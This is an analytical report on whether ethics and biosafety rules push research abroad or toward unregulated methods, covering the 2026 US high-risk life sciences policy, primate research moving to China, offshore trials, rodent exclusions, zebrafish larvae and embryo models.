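The policy still requires predicting an experiment's outcomes before it begins. Research that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes may receive funding, but only after a single government-wide body has checked that it is not the dangerous kind. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". A law firm's analysis on Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, describes the line between a potential outcome and a substantial risk as critical. Institutions will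 need a defensible way to draw that line, because a potential outcome leads to a review and a substantial risk leads to a ban.

### What the 2026 policy leaves open

The policy mainly sets conditions on funding, but it is broader than the stem cell limits were because it also addresses foreign partners and some privately funded work.

| Research | Position under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research with federal money, in any country | Banned |
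| Potentially dangerous research with federal money | Allowed after independent review |
| Any federally funded life science research in a "country of concern" | Banned |
| Other risky foreign research with federal money | Allowed if an agency is satisfied with the risk and the local oversight |
| Dangerous research with private money at an institution that receives federal life science funds | Not banned, but the institution must report it |
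| The same research at an institution without federal funds | Not banned; the government encourages voluntary oversight |
| Purely computational research | Not banned unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern |

The conditions on foreign work stop American agencies from paying for research abroad that they could not fund at home. For countries not on the government's list, the funding agency must check that the foreign institution meets American safety and security standards. Neither condition affects a foreign laboratory funded by its own government. The policy can only encourage other countries to end such research too.

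Withdrawing American funding may also remove one of the few ways American officials can influence a foreign laboratory. A grant can require safety standards and regular reports, but the missing Wuhan records suggest that these requirements have little effect if the recipient does not cooperate.

Privately funded work within the United States is a larger loophole than work moved abroad. In 2022, NIH's infectious disease institute said Boston University should have told it in advance about a coronavirus experiment whose researchers had acknowledged the institute's grants. The university answered that it had paid for the experiment itself and so had no duty to tell the agency. Nobody showed that the university had used its own funds to avoid the rules, but the case showed that a rule tied to funding can leave officials unaware of work at a laboratory they support.

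Under the new policy, institutions that receive federal life science money must look for such research and report it to their main funding agency every year. This extends an idea from the 2014 dual-use rules, which already required federally funded institutions to review privately funded work on the 15 listed agents. Institutions must now consider any biological agent. The agencies will include what they learn in annual reports to the White House.

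Those reports could eventually help to measure displacement. Officials could see whether privately funded work rose as federally funded work fell at the same institutions, which nobody could do systematically for stem cells after 2001. But there is no comparable count from before the policy, and agencies may treat the information as a trade secret. Companies and institutes with no federal funding need not report, although the government warns that ignoring its advice may count against them if they later apply for money. According to the policy, stopping the research at every American organisation would need further legislation. A working group is to consider rules for private funding.

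Researchers can also move from laboratory work to computational work. The policy permits software and models that design new forms of biological agents, but its restrictions apply once a proposal includes making one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to monitor this field instead of banning funding for it. A White House-led interagency group will track developments that involve both biology and artificial intelligence.

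This substitution would be harmless for some questions, because a computer model cannot infect anyone, but a design could help someone else make a dangerous organism. The policy's definition of serious harm includes harm from information, so the broad exemption for computational work is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. It may be easier to justify on practical grounds, since ordinary medical research uses the same models and a ban would be hard to enforce.

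### Supporters, critics and the delayed guidance

The administration presents the policy as simpler than the rules it replaces. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, calls it a "single, clear standard". NIH director Jay Bhattacharya says in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the government has explicitly banned this research for the first time.

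Some people who have long wanted stricter rules are less sure that the standard is clear. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, says officials could apply it in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive". *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news report extract republished by the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes him and Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins. She believes the government wants to discourage infectious disease research in general.

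Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, finds this implausible because NIH pays for so much of that research. He welcomes the decision to make scientists assess their own experiments, because they understand the work better than any programme officer. He also notes that most of the seven outcomes appeared in an expert report in 2004, so scientists have had two decades to get used to them.

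That answers the complaint that the categories are new, but not the complaint that their boundaries are unclear. A scientist may understand an experiment well and still not know whether an official will call its risk substantial. If the scientist gets this wrong, the institution can lose its current funding and up to five years of future funding. The review body may audit as many as a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work is not covered. Some scientists will probably avoid research near the boundary, including work that the policy allows.

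The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warns that the policy's broad categories could weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of risking a ban on useful research. He also saw the policy as a step towards bringing other countries up to American standards. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar concerns about preparedness. These critics mainly worry that the research will not happen. If they are right, the policy will do serious harm even if no work moves abroad.

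Much of this should depend on guidance from the funding agencies, but the policy gives them 180 days to issue it in one passage (until 16 January 2027) and 120 days in another (until 17 November 2026). NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, included NIH notices dated as late as 16 November but no guidance on this policy. The school told institutions to keep watching for it.

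All the research NIH has identified as potentially dangerous remains paused until the agency issues its requirements. Projects that stopped soon after the May 2025 order had by then waited about a year and a half. Some scientists could have found private money or foreign partners in that time, but no public count shows how many have.

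## When have scientists and clinical trials moved to countries with looser rules?

In at least two recent cases, people involved in the research said they had worked abroad because of rules at home. A team led from the United States and Spain made human-monkey embryos in China, and a New York fertility doctor completed an unapproved treatment in Mexico. Both cases were small compared with the growth of monkey research in China and the spread of drug trials around the world. Money, facilities, patients and animal supply explain much of both trends, and nobody has measured how much ethics rules contributed.

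### Why Nikos Logothetis left Germany

Nikos Logothetis studied perception at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen by recording from electrodes in monkeys' brains. In September 2014 the animal rights group SOKO Tierschutz published footage that an infiltrator had filmed in his laboratory. According to The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging* (2021), one monkey vomited on camera, apparently because electrodes had damaged blood vessels in its brain. About 800 people gathered outside the laboratory to demand an end to the work, and Logothetis and his family received death threats.

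In 2015 Logothetis announced that he would switch from monkeys to rodents in his research. No law or funding rule required this. The Max Planck Society (2018), which runs his institute, said the decision was "solely" his and that it had advised him against it. Logothetis partly blamed the society. Research Professional News reported at the time that he had complained in a letter about a lack of institutional support.

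German authorities later imposed a penalty order on Nikos Logothetis under animal welfare law. A penalty order is a punishment that takes effect without a trial unless the accused objects. He appealed, and the Max Planck Society suspended his supervision of animal experiments and stopped him from performing them. A court dismissed the case in December 2018, according to a timeline in Speaking of Research's *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020). He announced his move to Shanghai about a year later.

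The reasons Logothetis then gave the journal *Science* were mostly about what China offered. According to the interview, as quoted by Speaking of Research (2020), a group that defends animal experiments, the new facility was to house as many as 6,000 primates, Chinese groups excelled at genetic engineering, and the authorities and the public accepted primate research much more than in Europe. He was also 69, going by the birth date in Leopoldina's *Curriculum Vitae Professor Dr Nikos K. Logothetis*, and most German professors have retired by that age.

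German law still allowed monkey experiments and the Max Planck Society still wanted to fund them, so an ethics rule is a poor explanation for most of the move. His case is better evidence that public hostility and a long legal dispute can drive a scientist away. His switch to rodents also proved temporary, since he planned to return to monkeys in a country where he expected less trouble.

### How much monkey research moved

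Other scientists who went to China gave various reasons. Anna Wang Roe, who left Vanderbilt University in Tennessee to direct a new institute in Hangzhou, estimated that her team had spent a quarter of its time documenting the drugs it gave to monkeys. Her new university also offered a budget of $25 million over five years. Li Xiao-Jiang, a geneticist at Emory University in Atlanta, took a joint post in Beijing largely because of cost. By his figures, buying a monkey and keeping it for a year cost about $13,300 in the United States and $2,800 in China. In *From Europe to China* (2019), published by the Shenzhen research institute SIAT, a neuroscientist who finished a doctorate in Marseille in 2014 recalls fierce competition for permanent jobs in Europe and rapid improvement in Chinese research.

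National figures do not show a simple transfer of primate research from Europe to China. The European figures below come from Zimmer's *As Primate Research Drops in Europe, Overseas Options Appeal*, and the American ones from the US Department of Agriculture. The Chinese figures come from *Trends of laboratory nonhuman primate licensing in China between 2020 and 2024* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which reports a decline of 21 to 31 percent. The earlier Chinese total is calculated from that decline.

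| Place | What the figure counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Primates used in a year | nearly 10,000 (2008) | about 6,000 (2011) |
| United States | Primates used in a year | about 71,000 (2008) | about 76,000 (2017) |
| China | Captive laboratory macaques | about 290,000 (around 2013) | 200,000–230,000 (2024) |

The European drop came too early for the EU's current law on laboratory animals to have caused most of it. That law limits primate experiments to basic research, serious disease and a few other purposes, but it applied only from January 2013. Researchers told Zimmer they suspected that regulation, rising costs and public disapproval had together caused the drop. American use rose over a similar period, so some European work could have moved to the United States, though nobody has traced any that did.

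China publishes no comparable count of the animals that laboratories use each year. Ma and colleagues counted 430 licences to breed or use primates that the authorities issued between 2020 and 2024. The yearly total rose to 117 in 2023 and fell to 86 in 2024. Companies held 60 percent of the licences, so much of this activity is probably commercial drug testing and animal supply rather than brain research that European scientists might have relocated. Each licence covers an institution, regardless of how many animals it uses. The public database also goes back only five years, which rules out a comparison with the period when European numbers fell.

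A rough comparison suggests that work leaving Europe could explain only a small part of China's primate research. Around 2016, Chinese facilities housed more than 40,000 primates a year for research. Europe's annual count fell by roughly 4,000, so even if all of that work had moved to China, it would have accounted for at most a tenth of the Chinese total. The Economist attributes most of the growth in China and Japan to their own research programmes.

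Animal supply has since become a stronger reason to work in China. From 2010 to 2018 the country exported about 20,000 long-tailed macaques a year, Ma and colleagues report, and before the COVID-19 pandemic it supplied about half of American imports of monkeys for research. In January 2020 China banned the wildlife trade because of concern about the origins of the virus, and exports of laboratory monkeys stopped. Scientists who now go to China for monkeys may be responding to the resulting shortage rather than to ethics rules. The ban may also have made things worse for some animals. The Economist describes Chinese farms as well respected and says that alternative suppliers in Vietnam and Cambodia come closer to capturing monkeys from the wild.

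It is unclear whether a monkey fares worse in a Chinese laboratory than in a European one. Speaking of Research's *International Bias* (2020) points out that China combines central, regional and institutional oversight. But a 2026 review, *Animal models of critical illness in the Asia–Pacific region*, describes China's ethical standards as less enforceable than European or American ones, and its ethics committees as varying widely in independence and openness. According to Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains—including ours*, Mu-ming Poo, who recruited Logothetis, has promised that an international primate brain-mapping project he leads will meet the standards of every member country. Outsiders would have trouble checking this because Chinese institutions rarely have to publish their protocols or welfare outcomes.

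### Human-monkey embryos

In July 2019, the Spanish newspaper *El País* reported that a team led by Juan Carlos Izpisúa Belmonte of the Salk Institute in California had created embryos in China with both human and monkey cells, known as chimeras (Ansede, 2019). The team hoped eventually to grow human organs in animals for transplant.

Estrella Núñez, a biologist at the Catholic University of Murcia in Spain, said her team did its human-monkey chimera experiments in China because "in principle, they cannot be done here". Cook (2019), in *Spanish and US scientists go to China to create human-monkey chimeras*, quotes her and describes the project as exporting an ethical controversy. Lanese, in *First Human–Monkey Chimeras Developed in China*, repeats a newspaper's explanation that the team wanted "to avoid legal issues".

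In the United States, the obstacle was mainly that NIH does not allow federal money to pay for putting human stem cells into early monkey embryos. The team could in principle have looked for private money in California, as American stem cell researchers did after 2001.

China also had monkeys and expertise that were hard to get in California, even with money. Weizhi Ji's group in Kunming kept about 1,500 research monkeys and had recently learned to grow monkey embryos in a dish for about 20 days. In April 2021, the Salk and Kunming groups reported injecting human cells into 132 monkey embryos, only three of which were still alive on the nineteenth day.

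In an earlier study, reported in 2017, Izpisúa Belmonte's team put human cells into pig embryos, doing part of the work on farms in Spain and California. Only the monkey experiments moved to China, so a general dislike of Western rules is an unlikely explanation. Either the special restrictions on primates or the supply of monkey embryos could still explain the move, because research on pigs and research on monkeys differ in both respects.

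The restriction was meant to discourage making such embryos, but the team moved and still made them. Cook worries that human cells might enter a monkey's brain and make it conscious in a human way. DW's *Researchers create human-monkey embryo* (2021) reports that the researchers kept the embryos in dishes and ended the experiment within 20 days, so none could have reached that stage. The concern would be more serious if someone let such an embryo develop in a womb.

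### Mitochondrial replacement in Mexico

John Zhang, who ran the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, said his team went to Mexico because the United States had not approved the technique and in Mexico "there are no rules", The Independent reports. He added, "To save lives is the ethical thing to do."

Zhang's patients were a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to a disease of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Mitochondria carry a small amount of their own DNA, which a child inherits from the mother. Zhang's team moved the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor egg that had healthy mitochondria and no nucleus, then fertilised the resulting egg. The couple's son was born on 6 April 2016.

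American restrictions were the main reason for the move. In December 2015 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application to create an embryo with heritable genetic changes. The FDA wrote to Zhang in August 2017 that such research could not legally proceed in the United States without its authorisation, though an opinion article in The Asian Age suggested that the treatment might still have been legal there without public money.

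*Mitochondrial replacement techniques, Mexico and the legal unknowns* (Palacios-González, 2017) notes that the team created the embryo in New York and took it to Mexico to place it in the mother's womb. Doing that one step in Mexico was enough to complete the treatment.

Mexico also had rules. A 2017 Oxford University Press blog post suggests that Zhang meant only that Mexico had no specific law on this technique. On one reading of Mexican law, the team broke federal regulations on assisted fertilisation research. A researcher looking for a permissive country may therefore find one where nobody has yet applied the existing rules to the new method.

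The work probably produced worse science than a regulated trial would have. About 5 percent of the embryo's mitochondrial DNA still came from the mother. Dieter Egli, a stem cell scientist in New York, said this was ten times the level in laboratory studies and that the technique "was not carried out well", according to Scientific American's *"3-Parent Baby" Claim Raises Hopes--and Ethical Concerns*. The parents later declined further tests of the boy's mitochondria unless there was a medical benefit, so scientists may never learn whether the mother's mitochondrial DNA increased as he grew.

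Britain took a slower route. Parliament legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015, and a regulator decides each case. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies and said they planned to follow their development. Zhang's patients had an apparently healthy son nine years before that report. For a couple at risk of losing another child, the wait was a real drawback of a regulated service.

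### Why drug trials spread

Clinical trials moved abroad on a far larger scale. *Ethical and scientific implications of the globalization of clinical research* (Glickman, McHutchison and colleagues, 2009) examined 509 late-stage trials that the 20 largest American drug companies were running in November 2007. About a third of the trials took place entirely outside the United States, and more than half of the 24,206 trial sites were abroad. In 2010, the US health department's inspector general found that 80 percent of the drug applications approved in the 2008 financial year included data from foreign trials.

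*Clinical Research in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Boyd, 2009) notes that Glickman and colleagues describe both what drove companies to move trials abroad and what attracted them there. Running a trial in India could cost less than a tenth as much per patient as in the United States, and companies could recruit patients faster. Regulation at home had also become more burdensome, but this was only partly because of ethical review, since the burden also included paperwork and legal risk. Companies also need local trials to win approval in some foreign markets.

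Public Citizen's *The Ethical Implications of the Global Outsourcing of Clinical Research* (2013) puts more weight on weak oversight, listing it with speed and low cost among the attractions of developing countries. Glickman and colleagues cite a survey in which only 56 percent of 670 researchers in developing countries said that a local ethics board or health ministry had reviewed their work. This shows a risk to participants, but not that companies chose those countries because review was missing.

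Researchers sometimes run trials abroad because the disease they are studying is common there. Ezekiel Emanuel, then head of bioethics at NIH's hospital, thought Glickman and colleagues were too negative. Riska reports in *Globalisering av klinisk forskning* that Emanuel pointed to a trial in Costa Rica of a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The disease was common in Costa Rica, so the participants came from a population that stood to benefit.

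A few trials seem to have depended on a lower ethical standard. Around 2001 the American company Discovery Laboratories planned a trial in Latin America of a drug for premature babies with breathing trouble. Some babies would have received a placebo, although American hospitals already treated the condition with effective drugs of the same type. After campaigners publicised the plan, the company dropped the placebo group, which it could do without moving the trial to the United States.

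### Ethics dumping

The European Commission uses the term "ethics dumping" for researchers exporting practices that would be ethically unacceptable in Europe. Its examples include working without ethical approval, exploiting vulnerable people and giving trial participants inadequate care.

The animal rights group PETA applied the term to Logothetis. In *German Experimenter Dumps Ethics, Will Test on Live Monkey Brains in China*, Toliver accused him of trying to escape public scrutiny. PETA also asked the *Journal of Neurophysiology* to reject any research his group did in China, but the editor declined to judge papers by country. Speaking of Research argued that the charge could be true only if Chinese animal research went ahead without ethical approval or local authorisation.

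That reading is too narrow, because the Commission's general definition also covers approved research that Europe would find unacceptable. PETA's charge is still weak, since Germany permits invasive monkey experiments. It would be stronger if it concerned a specific experiment in Shanghai that a German authority had refused or would refuse to license. Zhang's treatment in Mexico fits the definition of ethics dumping much better, although he exported it from the United States rather than Europe.

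In 2018 an EU-funded project called TRUST published the *Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings* to combat ethics dumping. Under the code, researchers should involve local people in planning a study and obtain ethical review in the host country. If local protection for laboratory animals is inadequate, they should follow their home country's higher standard. The European Commission adopted the code for its research grants, which also require that work done outside the EU would have been legal in at least one member state.

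### Do rules that follow researchers work?

Nobody has shown that funders' rules of this kind reduce ethics dumping. No known study compares similar projects abroad with and without such rules, which would be a good test. Even basic checks are difficult. In *Ethical Review of Projects Involving Non-human Primates*, Sauer, Phillips and colleagues searched for public information on primate projects under the EU research programme that ran from 2007 to 2013, but found too little to establish with certainty how severe the experiments were. American officials had a similar problem with the missing laboratory records from Wuhan.

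Funders also lose their influence when a researcher stops needing their money. The European code could not have stopped Logothetis, whose new centre belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, or Zhang, who ran a private clinic.

Germany's 2002 law restricting embryonic stem cell research may have applied to German scientists working abroad, and researchers feared prosecution for joining foreign projects that used forbidden cell lines. In 2008 parliament limited the criminal penalties to work inside Germany. A law that covers work abroad could reach a scientist who changes funders, but it also exposes people to punishment for research that is legal where they do it.

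A regulator can instead control which results a company may use. Since 2008 the FDA has accepted data from foreign trials outside its direct supervision only if the researchers followed international standards, including independent ethical review and informed consent. This rule still affects companies that move their research abroad but want to sell at home, as does the EU's sales ban on animal-tested cosmetics. But enforcement is limited. The inspector general found that in the 2008 financial year the FDA inspected 1.9 percent of trial sites in the United States and 0.7 percent of those abroad.

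The penalty can be serious when inspectors do find misconduct. In 2015, after French inspectors discovered falsified heart readings at GVK Biosciences, a contractor in Hyderabad, the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending about 700 medicines that relied on the company's studies. False data may be easier to prove from records than a participant's lack of real consent.

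## Do rules push research towards animals, embryo models and organoids that they do not cover?

A researcher can sometimes avoid a rule without changing country, funder or laboratory by working on something that the rule does not define as an animal or an embryo. Much research falls just outside such definitions, but the definitions explain only some of it. The most direct evidence that a legal boundary shapes experiments comes from European work on very young zebrafish. American laboratories use mostly rats and mice, which the country's main animal welfare law leaves out, but so do laboratories in countries that protect these animals.

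### Which animals American law counts

The Animal Welfare Act of 1966 is the main US federal law on laboratory animals. In 1970 Congress extended it to warm-blooded animals in general, but the Department of Agriculture then wrote regulations that left out birds and laboratory-bred rats and mice. In 2000 the department settled a lawsuit with an animal rights group by agreeing to start writing rules for these animals. Congress blocked those rules by forbidding the department to spend money on changing the definition of "animal", according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's report *Regulation of laboratory rats, mice, and birds held up another year*.

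In May 2002 Congress wrote the exclusion into the Act itself. The text in USDA's *Animal Welfare; Definition of Animal* (2004) excludes birds, rats and mice only if they were bred for research. The Act therefore covers a wild mouse caught for an experiment but not its offspring born in the laboratory.

Most of these rodents still have some protection. NIH sets welfare conditions for the work it funds, and many institutions seek accreditation from a private body, AAALAC International. But government veterinarians do not inspect rat and mouse laboratories, and *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories* points out that a business or college with no federal research money can be exempt from both the Act and the NIH rules.

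### How many rats and mice?

Nobody in the United States has to publish a national count of laboratory rodents, so estimates differ widely. The veterinary association, in its report on the 2000 settlement, estimated 23 million rats and mice a year. The *Merck Veterinary Manual* cites an estimate of 25 to 30 million for 2023. The highest figure, 111.5 million, comes from *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories*, by the veterinarian Larry Carbone (2021).

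Carbone obtained records from 16 of the 30 institutions that receive the most NIH money. In a year, these institutions reported about 5.6 million rats and mice and 39,024 mammals of species that the Act covers, so 99.3 percent of the animals were rats and mice. Carbone assumed that the proportion was the same nationwide and used it to estimate the number of rats and mice from the 780,070 covered mammals that American laboratories reported in 2017–18.

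This method is very sensitive to small errors because the covered mammals are a small part of the total. If rats and mice made up 99.6 percent instead of 99.3, the estimate would rise to 195 million. At 99.9 percent, the highest share at any of the 16 institutions, the estimate would be nearly 780 million. Carbone puts the lower end of the range at about 21 million, which he considers implausible.

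Critics objected mainly to the sample. Bailoo, Panicker and Bennett (2021), in *#FactCheckNeeded*, note that the 16 institutions are less than 2 percent of registered research facilities and include no private companies. By their count, seven private facilities used just over a quarter of covered animals. A company that tests veterinary products, for example, might keep many guinea pigs and relatively few mice. EARA, a European group that supports animal research, reports in *US rodent numbers row* that the American industry association called the figure a huge overestimate.

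Carbone's own comparison with Germany supports this criticism. Rats and mice made up 97.9 percent of the mammals in German basic research in 2018, but only 76.3 percent of those in regulatory testing and routine production. If the share was 76.3 percent at the seven private facilities, and the same everywhere else as at Carbone's universities, the estimated American total would fall to roughly 84 million.

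Another way to estimate the total from his data is to scale up by funding. The 16 institutions received about 22 percent of NIH research funding. If rodent use is proportional to funding, all NIH-funded institutions together would use about 25 million rats and mice a year, not counting those used by companies and government laboratories. This estimate is also uncertain, because the institutions' figures may include breeding animals and surplus animals that nobody used in an experiment. The total is probably in the tens of millions, but the evidence is too limited for a much narrower estimate.

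### Did the exclusion make mice popular?

Laboratories also use many mice where the law protects them, which is evidence against the idea that scientists choose mice to avoid the Animal Welfare Act. British law covers every living vertebrate except humans, yet mice accounted for 56 percent of experimental procedures in 2025 and rats for another 9 percent, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026). In the EU and Norway, scientists used mice 4.46 million times for biomedical research in 2018. *Phase-In to Phase-Out*, a review that argues for replacing laboratory animals, attributes the preference for mice to their low cost and the ease of altering their genes.

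Researchers have also shifted between species that American law treats alike. Farris (2020), in *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms*, counted neuroscience papers by American authors from 1995 to 2017. Papers on mice increased and those on rats declined, although the Act excludes both. Papers on zebrafish increased and those on clawed frogs declined, although the Act covers neither because they are cold-blooded. Farris found similar trends outside the United States. She attributes these trends mainly to the genetic tools that scientists developed for a few species in the 1980s and 1990s.

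This does not rule out a smaller effect. We cannot tell from a preference for mice over rats whether oversight put anyone off using rabbits or dogs. At the American universities Carbone studied, 0.7 percent of the mammals were neither rats nor mice, compared with 2.1 percent in German basic research. Some of that gap could come from scientists avoiding inspections, but it could also come from how Carbone had to count, since his rodent figures may include breeding animals while his figures for other mammals do not.

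Carbone spent 18 years preparing animal-use reports at a Californian university. In his experience, administrators and scientists know that using more of the covered species would bring inspections they would rather avoid. He has no data on how often this changes their choice of species. Comparing the years before and after the exclusion would not help much, because the exclusion began in the early 1970s, before the genetic tools that made mice so useful.

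### Fish larvae in Europe

The EU's 2010 directive on laboratory animals covers all vertebrates except humans. *General Provisions*, its opening chapter, includes fish larvae once they feed independently. Before that stage, fish generally fall outside the law unless the researchers plan to keep them alive beyond it and the experiment is likely to cause them lasting suffering.

The directive does not say when independent feeding begins. Norecopa, Norway's centre for alternatives to animal experiments, confirms in *EU Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes* that neither EU nor Norwegian law defines it more exactly. *Zebrafish*, a set of housing recommendations, puts it at 120 hours after fertilisation for zebrafish in water at 28.5°C. Fish develop at different speeds in warmer or cooler water, so 120 hours is a convention rather than a fixed biological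 point.

Some laboratories plan experiments to end before zebrafish reach the age at which ethics approval is required. *Sulphonamide derivatives with a triazine core as novel inducers of apoptosis*, a study of possible brain tumour drugs, explains that zebrafish work needs no approval up to five days after fertilisation and reports that all its procedures stayed within that limit. *Caffeine-Cyclodextrin Complexes as Solids* says that early embryos were chosen to comply with the "3Rs", the principle that scientists should replace animals, reduce their numbers and refine experiments to cause less suffering. It also notes that the work required no permit.

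The law encourages this choice. According to *Diving into drug-screening*, a review of zebrafish in antibiotic research, the directive treats the use of embryonic stages as a replacement for animals or a refinement, because embryos are likely to suffer less than adult fish. If a laboratory would otherwise have tested its compounds on adult fish or mice, using embryos is the kind of method substitution lawmakers wanted. But ethics statements do not show what the laboratory would otherwise have done, and no known study has surveyed enough researchers to estimate a displacement rate. Young zebrafish are also cheap, small and transparent, so many laboratories would probably use them without any legal advantage.

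Whether the substitution is benign depends on what a four-day-old fish can feel. *Zebrafish as an Integrative Model for Central Nervous System Research* acknowledges that larvae this young pull away from harmful stimuli, but argues that emotional experience is unlikely because their forebrain is immature. This argument assumes that feeling depends on the forebrain, but some scientists think that structures in the midbrain are enough.

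Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, leaves the question open. He regards all adult vertebrates as "sentience candidates". By this he means that the evidence makes their sentience a realistic possibility that policymakers should not ignore, and that the evidence is detailed enough to help them design precautions. He recommends that further research on vertebrates focus on the juvenile and larval stages.

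### Invertebrates

Cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, are the only invertebrates the EU directive covers. They were added because of scientific evidence that they can experience pain and distress. *Cephalopod Research and EU Directive 2010/63/EU* (2015) calls this a major but not unexpected change, since officials had spent years revising the previous directive. The paper lists unequal protection between member states and new knowledge about animal welfare among the reasons for the revision, but does not list scientists switching to octopuses to avoid the rules on mice.

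Birch also counts adult insects and many crustaceans, including crabs and lobsters, as sentience candidates, but EU law on animal experiments covers neither group. Farris counted 53 papers by American neuroscientists on the fruit fly *Drosophila* in 1997 and 106 in 2017, while papers on all other insects fell from 28 to 16. If researchers had been looking for unregulated animals, work on other insects should have grown too, so the fruit fly's genetic tools are again the better explanation.

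### The 14-day limit on human embryos

Many countries forbid scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. An American government advisory board proposed the limit in 1979, and a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock did so in 1984. Britain made it law in 1990. Researchers there must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a band of cells that marks the future head-to-tail axis. After it forms, an embryo can generally no longer split into twins, so some people believe an individual begins to develop at this point.

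The 14-day limit had no practical effect for decades because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 two groups, in Cambridge and New York, reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Any displacement caused by the limit itself must therefore be recent.

Preventing suffering is a weak reason for ending embryo research at 14 days. Birch considers a human fetus a sentience candidate only from the start of the second trimester, about three months into pregnancy. He concludes that a much longer limit would still avoid research on sentient embryos, but adds that the dispute over the limit is mostly about other values.

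### Why embryo models fell outside the law

An embryo model is a structure grown from stem cells that resembles an early embryo. In 2021 researchers reported models of the human blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that forms about five days after fertilisation. By 2023 others had made models with features of an embryo at about 14 days.

Lawmakers had mostly written their definitions with fertilised eggs in mind. The British act of 1990 defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, an anti-abortion campaigner argued in court that a cloned human embryo would be outside the act because nobody had fertilised an egg to make it. The High Court agreed in November 2001. Parliament quickly banned putting cloned embryos in a womb, and the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling two months later. In 2003 the House of Lords confirmed that the act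 covered cloned embryos, because Parliament had meant to regulate all human embryos created outside the body.

Parliament amended the definition of an embryo in 2008 to include an egg undergoing any process that could result in an embryo, but embryo models do not start from an egg. The act also does not specify what makes something a human embryo, so it gives no clear test for a structure that resembles one but has never been shown to be able to develop into a baby.

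Other countries define embryos more broadly. Australian law includes an entity made by any process that starts organised human development, if it has the potential to reach the primitive streak stage. In 2021 Australia's licensing committee decided that this definition covered a blastocyst model a Melbourne group had made from skin cells. In the United States, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment's funding ban extends to organisms derived by "any other means" from ordinary human cells, so an American funder has to consider whether a model is an organism.

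### Did researchers choose models to avoid the limit?

The 14-day limit gives scientists a reason to use embryo models. Organs begin to form in the third and fourth weeks of development, and some miscarriages and birth defects begin then. Scientists who make embryo models often describe them as a way to study this period without using embryos.

But the 14-day rule cannot explain why researchers began making embryo models. They built mouse models before comparable human ones, although the rule did not apply to mouse embryos. The human blastocyst models of 2021 imitate a stage that British scientists may legally study in real embryos. Models are also easier to obtain in large numbers, because patients donate a limited number of embryos, whereas a laboratory can grow models in large batches. Researchers can also alter the cells' genes before growing them into models. In the United States, the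 ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos may be another reason to use models.

The limit is a more plausible reason for making models of the third week and beyond, where the legal alternatives are animal embryos or tissue from ended pregnancies. But this research does not quite fit this report's definition of displacement, because scientists had never grown human embryos to that age and so there was no earlier work to displace. The limit may have led some scientists to make models instead of trying to grow embryos for longer, but no published survey establishes how many.

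Researchers also need real embryos to check their models against, just as they needed embryonic stem cells to check induced ones. They can compare a model of a day-10 embryo with a living embryo of the same age, but for day 20 they must rely largely on monkeys and old collections of preserved specimens. This is one argument for a longer limit. In late 2024 Britain's fertility regulator backed extending the limit to 28 days, though only Parliament can change the law.

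### Guidance on embryo models

Professional bodies have responded faster than legislatures. The ISSCR revised its international guidelines in 2021 and divided embryo models into two groups. "Integrated" models, which contain the tissues that would form the placenta and yolk sac as well as those that would form the body, needed full review by a specialist committee. "Non-integrated" models, which lack some of these tissues, needed only to be reported. In the same revision, the society stopped prohibiting research that grows real embryos beyond 14 days, and called for public discussion before any country allowed it.

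The distinction between the two groups soon became hard to apply, partly because a model that lacks some tissues can still be quite advanced. The society dropped the distinction in 2025. The revised guidelines require a scientific justification, a defined end point and appropriate oversight for every three-dimensional embryo model. The society prohibits placing a human model in the womb of a person or an animal, or growing one in the laboratory to the point where it might survive as a baby.

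Britain has had its own code of practice for embryo models since July 2024, written by a group that the University of Cambridge and the Progress Educational Trust brought together. Under the code, researchers should submit projects to a new oversight committee and grow each model for no longer than the research requires. The code bans transferring models to a womb but sets no single time limit for growing them, because a model may skip early stages or develop at a different speed from an embryo. Compliance is voluntary, so although universities, funders and journals can insist on it, a private laboratory can legally ignore the code.

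### Neural organoids as a replacement for animals

Neural organoids are grown from stem cells to imitate part of a brain. NIH has promoted organoids in general as an alternative to fetal tissue, and in 2025 it announced an $87 million centre to standardise them and reduce reliance on animals. The centre planned to start with organs such as the liver and lung, which raise no serious question about sentience.

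Brain organoids pose a harder problem. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, sees a strong case for using them, because mice are poor models of conditions such as depression and autism, and human organoids carry human genes. Replacing a mouse with an organoid may spare an animal that almost everyone accepts can suffer, but it could also create something new that can suffer and that animal law does not cover.

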